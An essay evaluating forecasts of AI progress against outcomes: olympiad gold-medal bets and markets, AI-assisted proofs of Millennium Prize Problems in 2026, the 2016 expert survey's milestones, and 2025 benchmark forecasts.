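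In July 2024, DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, solved the other three. AlphaProof had several days to work, so even a gold would not have met Christiano's terms. The Manifold price rose by 20 percentage points when an online article, later retracted, revealed the result early, and by 30 when DeepMind confirmed it. The price was about 70% in the autumn, so it was probably between 20% and 40% before the news.

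Traders on Manifold discussed what could still go wrong: the problems might not suit the AI, or DeepMind might fail to fit days of computation into four and a half hours, or it might decide that another attempt wasn't worth the cost. But the market's probability kept rising, to about 85% around the start of 2025. In February, when DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 84% of the olympiad geometry problems set since 2000, traders were buying at 91%.

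Then the odds fell. In March, leading language models scored less than 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO. A few weeks later, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored about 25%. The price in Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a separate market about the 2025 contest alone, fell from around 70% to 52%. The price in the main market had dropped to 45% before the result. One forum commenter later recalled that it had fallen from about 50% to 26% in the final week because nobody had reported an attempt.

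Traders were much less confident in July than in February. They may not have lost faith in the technology, since they were also betting on whether a company would enter the contest, follow the rules and publish its score. After OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the price jumped to 93%. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost, and the market paid out.

### The open-source trap

Since March 2021, Metaculus forecasters have been predicting the date of an olympiad gold in *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), question 6728 on the site. Before the 2025 result, the median date was April 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from February 2025 to March 2028. Compared with that median, AI's gold in July 2025 might seem nine months early.

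That comparison would be wrong because the question is about an open-source system, and neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's was open-source. A forecaster certain that DeepMind would win gold in 2025 could still have chosen 2026, to allow time for someone to build and release an open-source version.

Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) was also about a different event, since the models that won gold were experimental ones that the public couldn't use. Its median was December 2025, from only 21 forecasters.

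A copy of a third page, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), shows both medians. At that time, forecasters expected gold from a publicly available language model in January 2026 and from an open-source AI, the stricter requirement, about five months later, in June 2026. The gap between the open-source question and one that allowed any system should be even longer.

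The same confusion may explain a large gap between markets in early 2025. A Manifold user pointed out that real-money markets gave about 30%, while Manifold gave 70%. Another user replied that the real-money markets were probably about open-source AI.

### How much the gold medal revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) appeared less than three weeks after the results. It argued that the medal gave little new information about what AI could do, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had already solved.

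Epoch AI relied mainly on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. DeepMind's Deep Think had already solved a harder USAMO problem, rated 30, in May, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. The remaining 2025 problem was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal" and has given to only two other olympiad problems since 2000. No system got even its final answer right. The contest therefore had almost no problems in the difficulty range that would have revealed a new ability.

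The solutions supported the same conclusion. Problem 3 was about functions that satisfy a certain divisibility condition. Trying prime numbers is an obvious first step that leads to the solution, and the models took it, as human contestants would. On problem 1, the easiest, a person can see that removing a line from one side of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to establish this.

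Epoch AI did think that the models' reliability was new. The models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Reliability matters more than the ratings might suggest, because a system can go from rarely winning gold to usually winning it without solving any harder kind of problem. A model with an independent 70% chance of solving each of five problems will solve all five only about 17% of the time. At 95% per problem, it will do so about 77% of the time.

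The author's own forecasts also suggest that the result was more surprising than the later article implied. In the weeks before the contest, he gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if DeepMind released its results. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. A model that solves five of the six problems must solve at least one of those two, so his forecast implied at most a 5% chance of what OpenAI and DeepMind achieved, a surprisal of at least 4.3 bits.

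He could argue that by "problem 3" he meant a hard problem, and that the one in 2025 was only moderately difficult. That is fair, since he had warned that the medal would depend on the mix of problems. Even so, he expected AI to win gold with a specialised prover, and general language models won it instead. Some Manifold traders had also expected a specialised prover to win, after watching language models fail at proofs in March. These forecasts were more accurate about whether AI would win gold than about how it would do so. But specialised provers were not far behind, as a formal proof system from the company Harmonic solved the same five problems.

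The Forecasting Research Institute called the olympiad result "even more surprising" than the scores on MATH and the other benchmarks. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view, because the institute compared the result with forecasts from 2022, while Epoch AI compared it with what AI could do in June 2025. Most of the progress that would have surprised a forecaster from 2022 had already happened by then. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

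### Perfect scores in 2026

Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by 2025. By his definition it did not, although the 2024 result could have been disputed. AlphaProof solved problem 6 that year, which almost no students did. But Christiano had specified in 2021 that problem 3 would count as the hardest if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. It solved problem 6 with a long case-by-case analysis that no person would want to write, so Christiano had some reason to exclude problems of that type.

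AI solved the hardest problem at the next contest. In July 2026, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42. Chen described it as the lightest of three models in its family and reported that the company planned to make it open-source. Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline, and RedNote said the organisers had graded its solutions. The American investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored 42.

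The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, ran AFP's report under the headline *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. AI's perfect score matched those of the top seven of 666 contestants. AI had already matched the silver medallists in 2024, though with more time, and the weakest gold medallists in 2025. These earlier results make the perfect score look much less sudden, although AI went from no progress on a "brutal" problem to full marks in only a year.

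### Who was surprised, and when

The table lists the forecasts that allowed for any AI system, whether or not it was open to the public.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | at least 16% | at most 2.6 bits |
| early 2022 | Manifold traders | 40–58% | 0.8–1.3 bits |
| June–October 2022 | XPT domain experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
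| June–October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| autumn 2024 | Manifold traders | about 70% | 0.5 bits |
| February 2025 | Manifold traders | 91% | 0.1 bits |
| before the result in 2025 | Manifold traders | 45% | 1.2 bits |

Judged by forecasts made about three years earlier, the gold medal was a big surprise to the superforecasters and a smaller one to Christiano and the XPT's experts. By the method used for the bet, the experts beat the superforecasters by 1.9 bits, nearly twice Yudkowsky's margin over Christiano. But all these forecasts were about the same event, so they provide only one test of several forecasters.

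A year before the 2025 olympiad, after DeepMind's silver, traders thought an AI was more likely than not to win gold. Anyone who called the gold shocking in July 2025 either hadn't followed the previous year's results or was surprised by something more specific, such as a language model writing five complete proofs.

Forecasts didn't always become more accurate as the contest approached. The traders were closer to the truth five months before it than in the last few weeks, because the poor USAMO scores and the companies' silence were misleading. The early Manifold traders also did better than the XPT's superforecasters, who had worked much harder on their forecasts. This may well have been luck, since only a handful of people had set the early price, and they were betting play money.

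## Famous unsolved problems in mathematics: forecasts before the Riemann hypothesis was proved

Many experts thought famous unsolved problems would be a very different challenge for AI from olympiad problems. Unlike olympiad contestants, research mathematicians can't assume that a problem has a solution they could find in an afternoon. Most of the dated forecasts are about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002. Six remained: the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, the Navier–Stokes problem, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills problem.

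By December 2026, AI had helped to solve two of the six problems. The largest poll closed a year before the first of these results, and the median expert in it gave a 20% chance that AI would help to solve at least one of the six by 2030.

### Navier–Stokes in September, Riemann in November

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can.

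A week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's staff had set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to solve an easier problem on fluids without internal friction. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and shared the most useful ideas among the groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. Another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean so a computer could check every step.

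The agents also had human work to build on. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy, but their solutions needed an irregular outside force on the fluid, while the prize problem required a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, said these two were the heroes of the story.

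The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that encodes how the primes are spread out. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account. He directed the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

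The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean community checked that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves the statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). People will take much longer to understand the argument. Alpöge's attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

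### What the LEAP panel expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

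People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, but the results hardly changed. They planned to repeat questions to see how opinions shift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first repeat, on AI's impact on society by 2040.

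LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey on mathematics that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. In it, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by each of three dates.

| Deadline | Lower quartile of experts | Median expert | Upper quartile of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
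| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

A quarter of the experts thought AI had at least an even chance by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less. Superforecasters, the public and all four groups of experts had similar medians. None of the four groups was made up of mathematicians, but at least one respondent was one, and wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

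Experts who gave low probabilities often argued that language models could only recombine known ideas, and that these problems needed new ones. Several thought AI would need an entirely new design. One doubted that companies had much economic incentive to build AI that could solve such problems, but OpenAI later spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes, by one employee's estimate. Another cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI solved one of the problems, that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them.

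Experts who gave high probabilities mostly thought that better language models would be enough, especially if the models worked with mathematicians and tools such as Lean. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in much this way.

### How one superforecaster reached 40%

In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains his own answers to the question. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

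1. He read the rules. LEAP counts a problem as solved only if the Clay Institute reports a solution. The institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025, so he put that chance close to zero.
2. He looked at the history. The problems were about a century old on average, and mathematicians had solved only one, which suggested slow progress.
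3. He considered AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks but wasn't sure how relevant they were. He also reminded himself that a problem can be extremely hard for people and fairly easy for a machine.
4. He considered how far to trust Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and that the result would come within a year or a year and a half. This influenced Mayland more than anything else.
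5. He imagined that his forecast had failed and looked for the likeliest cause. He decided he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it.

Mayland's 40% was about twice the superforecasters' median of 20.5%. He suggested that others might not have seen Hassabis's statement, or might have given more weight to the Clay Institute's rules.

Hassabis's forecast turned out to be roughly right. Press reports later identified his problem as Navier–Stokes, and the year and a half he had given ended in July 2026. A different company solved the problem about two months later. Hassabis had inside knowledge of DeepMind's project, but he also had a commercial reason to sound confident. Many of the experts who gave low probabilities ignored or dismissed statements like his.

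A trader on the play-money market *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* had used only the history. The trader added up about 500 years of work across all the problems and found one solution, a rate of 1 in 500 per problem per year. With six problems left and seven years to go until 2030, that gives:

6 × 7 / 500 = 8.4%

The trader rounded this up to 9%. The calculation covers solutions by anyone, but it assumes that future mathematicians will have no better tools than past ones.

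### Smaller polls and markets

Several forecasting sites had similar questions, mostly with few participants. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030.

The Metaculus forecasts had become more pessimistic as AI improved. In January 2025, the median was December 2033, with a 39.3% chance before 2030. By August 2025, a month after AI won gold at the math olympiad, the chance before 2030 had fallen to 26.8%. There were so few forecasters that one or two people could have caused the whole change.

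Larger groups answered two simpler questions. In isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 38% in November 2025. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters put the chance at 58% in a forecast made no later than early 2026. Multiplying the two gives about a 22% chance of an AI solution before 2028. This figure is rough, because an early solution was probably more likely than a late one to come from people.

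In July 2025, play-money traders put the chance at 31% in *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* but gave 55% to the years 2025–2029 in *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* These are nearly the same event, so anyone who noticed the gap could have profited by betting on both markets, but apparently too few people cared to close it.

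Forecasters also correctly predicted some failures. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), the final estimate from 87 forecasters was a 0.1% chance of a solution before July 2025. But the question stayed open until the deadline, when the answer was obvious.

### How the wording changes the answer

LEAP's criteria are stricter than its condition that AI "substantially assist" suggests. Most of a panel of five specialists must agree that AI's part was original and important, and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Navier–Stokes could fail this test even though AI agents wrote the proof, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were already close.

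The Riemann hypothesis might raise the same problem. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft proof of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. If correct, the draft would show that people could prove the hypothesis unaided, but Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

The Riemann proof does not meet the condition of "operating independently", because it took months of guidance from an expert. Navier–Stokes is borderline. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved the agents around and passed ideas between groups, but Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the mathematicians coordinating the agents did not contribute as subject experts.

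Whether a proof gets peer-reviewed depends more on journals than on AI. OpenAI released an ordinary written proof of Navier–Stokes, which referees can read. The Riemann proof is 250,000 pages long, too long for any referee, so it might wait years for publication, even though a computer has already checked it far more thoroughly than a referee would. Another market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, avoids some of this trouble by accepting the Clay Institute's approval instead of a journal paper.

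| Condition | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| AI gave substantial help | yes, though people were close | yes |
| AI worked independently | arguable | no |
| peer-reviewed when announced | no | no |
| earliest recognition by the Clay Institute | September 2028 | November 2028 |

The last row assumes that the institute counts the announcements as publication, which would be generous. The institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture more than seven years after the proof was published. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

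LEAP's question for 2027 will therefore probably resolve as "No", even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Mayland's forecast of 2% and the lower quartile's 3% will then look very accurate, whether they were low because those experts had read the rules or because they doubted AI.

### How surprising the solutions were

The table shows the surprisal under each forecast, assuming that the 2026 solutions meet its conditions.

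| Forecast made | Source | Event | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | play-money market | AI solution before 2030 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| July 2025 | second play-money market | AI solution in 2025–2029 | 55% | 0.9 bits |
| August–September 2025 | median LEAP expert | AI solves or assists by 2027 | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| August–September 2025 | median LEAP expert | AI solves or assists by 2030 | 20% | 2.3 bits |
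| August–September 2025 | median LEAP expert | AI solves or assists by 2040 | 60% | 0.7 bits |
| November 2025 | 230 Metaculus forecasters | next solution comes from AI | 38% | 1.4 bits |
| by early 2026 | 182 Metaculus forecasters | anyone's solution before 2028 | 58% | 0.8 bits |
| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus forecasters | independent, peer-reviewed AI solution before 2030 | 26.5% | 1.9 bits |

The LEAP experts' forecast for 2040 gives a surprisal of only 0.7 bits, but this is misleading because a later deadline always gives a lower surprisal, and the experts expected most of that probability to fall in the 2030s. The fairest measure uses the earliest deadline that includes the event, which depends on how the experts read the rules. If they ignored the Clay Institute's two-year wait, the deadline is 2027, and their 10% forecast gives at least 3.3 bits. If they allowed for the wait, "by 2030"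 meant a solution published by the end of 2028, and their 20% forecast gives at least 2.3 bits. Both figures are minimums because the solution came well before either date. They are comparable to the olympiad gold's surprisal of 3.5 bits, based on the forecasts of the XPT's domain experts.

The error looks larger when measured in years. A straight line between the experts' 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 reaches 50% in mid-2038, almost twelve years after OpenAI's announcement. If they had allowed two to seven years for the institute to recognise a solution, they expected the solution between about 2031 and 2036, five to ten years later than it came. So there is a dated poll to support a claim that AI solved a Millennium problem "a decade early", whereas there was none for the same claim about Go. But the poll also shows how uncertain the experts were.

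### Reactions to the Riemann proof

The forecasts above were about solving any of the six problems, so the probability for the Riemann hypothesis alone should be lower. If the six problems were independent and equally likely to be solved, the median expert's 20% for 2030 would imply less than 4% for each, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would carry about 4.8 bits of surprise.

Expectations about the Riemann hypothesis itself also look too pessimistic. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that many people were surprised by how soon the proof came. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, 24 years later than it did. In March he had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Prediction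 markets had also given low odds of a proof.

By then there had been plenty of warning. OpenAI had settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, Fortune (2026) had covered Alpöge and Claude's solution of the Jacobian conjecture in July, and the Navier–Stokes problem had been solved in September. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters nevertheless gave only a 10% chance that an additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The word "additional" suggests that they already knew about Navier–Stokes. If so, this forecast took the first result into account, and we can add its 3.3 bits to the 2.3 bits for their 2030 forecast even though the two events are related. The total is about 5.6 bits, slightly more than the surprise of the olympiad gold for the XPT's superforecasters.

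However, 10% was not unreasonable for a period of a few months. Alpöge had been working on the problem privately with Claude, and a forecaster outside Anthropic could not know how far they had got.

Most of the reactions Torres collected were about whether the proof was right and what it might lead to. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who compiled the code himself, called it "an historic moment". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected the proof to stand but thought extracting its ideas would take years. Neither remark shows when the speaker had expected a proof.

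Even an accurate quotation from Tao, used as earlier writers used Coulom's on Go, would be weak evidence that experts thought the proof was decades away, because Tao was speculating and was only one person. A quarter of LEAP's experts had given AI at least a 50% chance of solving or helping to solve some Millennium problem by 2030.

### Forecasts that are still open

LEAP's question for 2030 could still resolve as "Yes", because the Clay Institute could recognise the Navier–Stokes proof in the autumn of 2028. But if recognition takes as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, it won't come before late 2033, and the 2030 question will also resolve as "No". The experts' median of 20% would then score better than Mayland's 40%, even though he correctly expected faster progress.

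The stricter Metaculus question can stay open until 2070, but the Navier–Stokes proof could settle it much sooner if a journal accepts the paper and Metaculus decides that the agents worked independently. If that happened in 2027, the forecasters' median of December 2035 would be about eight years too late.

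## Lists of milestones: which came early, on time and late

Most of the cases so far are famous successes, so a fairer test uses forecasts that covered many tasks before anyone knew which would become famous. The best early list comes from a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The researchers were about right on how many of the survey's tasks AI would manage by early 2023, but they expected too much progress in games and robotics, too little in language, and far too little in mathematics.

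### The 2016 survey of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a survey of machine learning researchers conducted in May and June 2016. Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Each respondent saw only some of the 32 tasks, so each forecast comes from a small number of people, such as 30 for folding laundry and 45 for the Putnam Competition.

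Survey respondents predicted when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A forecast could therefore be exactly right even if nobody performed the task until a year after the predicted date.

Some respondents were asked for the year by which a task would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and others for the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The two versions of the question often produced inconsistent answers. For writing a song that reaches the US Top 40, the first group's median for a 50% chance was ten years, but the second group gave only a 27.5% chance within ten years. The paper averages the results from the two versions.

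The table counts the paper's median waits from June 2016. Except where the table names a particular system, outcomes up to February 2023 come from Levermore (2023), who graded all 32 tasks.

| Task | Median wait | Date implied | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beat the best humans at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 3 years | mid-2019 | not by February 2023 | late |
| play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 years | early 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in July 2019 | on time |
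| fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 years | early 2022 | not by February 2023 | late |
| beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 6 years | mid-2022 | not by February 2023 | probably late |
| answer easy factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 7.2 years | late 2023 | done by February 2023 | slightly early |
| transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 7.8 years | early 2024 | done by February 2023 | a year early |
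| write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 years | late 2024 | done by February 2023 | over a year early |
| beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years | early 2025 | Agent57, 2020, if 57 games are enough | five years early, or unclear |
| write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 9.6 years | early 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023 | nearly three years early |
| answer open-ended factual questions, using the web | 9.8 years | spring 2026 | done by February 2023 | three years early |
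| match the best contestants in the Putnam Competition | 33.8 years | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | about 24 years early |
| routinely find and prove theorems for top mathematics journals | 43.4 years | late 2059 | proofs by 2026, but people usually chose the theorems | decades early, if it counts |

Several of these grades are debatable. Levermore marked the Atari task as not done, although DeepMind reported in 2020 that its program Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark, a professional tester's score, on all 57 games in the usual test set. The survey's wording was "all Atari games", and there are hundreds. In StarCraft II, a real-time war game, DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked players in 2019, but it received data from the game's software, whereas the survey's task allowed only a video of the screen.

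Levermore first marked the essay milestone as not done, partly because the best public model's essays were good but not excellent. Within weeks, he wrote in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* that he thought GPT-4 met the standard, though he had not looked into it in depth.

The Putnam forecast was the biggest clear miss. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. By Levermore's figures, the median respondent who named years gave this task a 10% chance of being achieved within 15 years. It was achieved in less than ten, so the surprisal was more than 3.3 bits, similar to the XPT domain experts' surprisal for the olympiad gold medal.

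### Right about the number, wrong about the tasks

Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a 90% credible interval of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about 9. If they had been consistently too cautious, the actual number should have been much higher than that.

He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where 1 means the task was done and 0 means it wasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened their score to about 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

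A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than knowing nothing about the individual tasks. Someone who gave every task a 9 in 32 chance would have scored 0.22. Levermore's method rounds most probabilities down, which probably makes the researchers look a little worse than they were. Even so, they seem to have predicted the overall pace of progress much better than they predicted which tasks would come first.

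The grades for individual tasks show where the respondents went wrong. Levermore used only the respondents who named years, so his medians differ somewhat from the paper's. By his figures, respondents gave eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being done by the time of grading, and AI had done four of them. The four late tasks were StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, and learning to play half of the Atari games after 20 minutes' practice. AI had also done six tasks with a median forecast of ten years. Five of these involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, and the sixth was making a video of a scene from a new angle.

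These failures may partly reflect a lack of effort, since researchers can publish machine learning papers without working on tasks like folding laundry. A laboratory with Google's resources could perhaps have mastered Angry Birds by 2019 if it had wanted to. The survey asked what such a laboratory could do, but Levermore had to grade the milestones by whether anyone had achieved them.

### The question about Go

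The 2016 survey began seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the respondents already knew that a program could beat humans at Go. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI researchers expected to wait more than a decade for this, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they did.

The actual question was when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. The program would have to learn from about 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo.

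The paper's median for this milestone was 17.6 years, or early 2034. By Levermore's figures it was 8.5 years, which shows again how much the form of the question matters. AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. That was a large improvement, but still about a hundred times as many games as Lee had played.

The forecast is easy to misquote because shortening the question to "beat humans at Go" drops the limit on training games. The forecast is about how efficiently programs learn, so it can't be used to judge whether AlphaGo was a surprise.

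### How the dates moved by 2023

Researchers have since repeated the survey. The 2019 version, *Forecasting AI Progress*, had 296 respondents and gave earlier dates than the original for some tasks, including assembling any LEGO set and writing a Top 40 song. Grace and colleagues ran the survey again in 2022 and in October 2023. The 2023 survey was much larger: AI Impacts counted 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (a 15% response rate), and each task received about 250 forecasts.

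ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasts for 21 of the 32 original tasks moved earlier between those surveys and 11 moved later, but the average change was only one year. In the latest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date in the previous survey. In the 2016 survey, the date was 2061.

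In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, however, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared had later forecast dates in 2023 than in 2016, and 3 had earlier ones. Much of this shift comes from the survey's design rather than from researchers becoming more pessimistic over seven years of fast progress. The 2023 survey asked how many years remained, even for tasks that AI had arguably done, so every answer had to be later than October 2023. Four of the 18 tasks had 2016 forecast dates that had already passed, such as early 2020 for poker and early 2022 for laundry, so those dates could only move later.

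The most distant forecasts moved much earlier between 2016 and 2023. In 2016, researchers expected AI to take until about 2050 to succeed in the Putnam Competition and to write a *New York Times* bestseller. In 2023, they expected both within ten years. Their forecast for proving publishable theorems moved from 2059 to about 2045.

One of the seven new tasks in the 2023 survey was to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, "without more input from humans". Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing this by 2050, 27 years away and later than for any other task on the list. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. Whether they worked without human input is arguable, but even if a fully independent solution took another five years, it would still come nearly two decades early.

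This forecast and the 2016 forecast for the Putnam are the best evidence that experts thought an AI achievement was decades away. Both come from surveys rather than from one person, and both were made before the events. But the respondents were experts in AI, not mathematics, and the form of the question had a large effect in 2023 as well. Among researchers forecasting when machines would do every task better than people, those who named years gave a median of 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities implied 34. If the form had a similar effect on the mathematics question, asking only for years might have produced a date in the early 2040s, which would still have been far too late.

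### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, asks its readers to forecast the coming year, whereas the surveys of researchers look decades ahead. Its first survey collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, whose forecast *AI 2027* describes AI rapidly automating its own development.

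The respondents were far from typical, and were probably more likely than most people to expect too much of AI. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date the researchers gave in 2023. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

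They forecast the best scores on five benchmarks. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, scored so that the provided code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Cybench uses problems from professional hacking contests. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

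The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain that the median forecast implied. Both gains are measured from the scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, which some respondents had not yet seen.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
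| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. FrontierMath looked hard to forecast, since o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The RE-Bench result is less certain, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, tested on only five of the seven problems.

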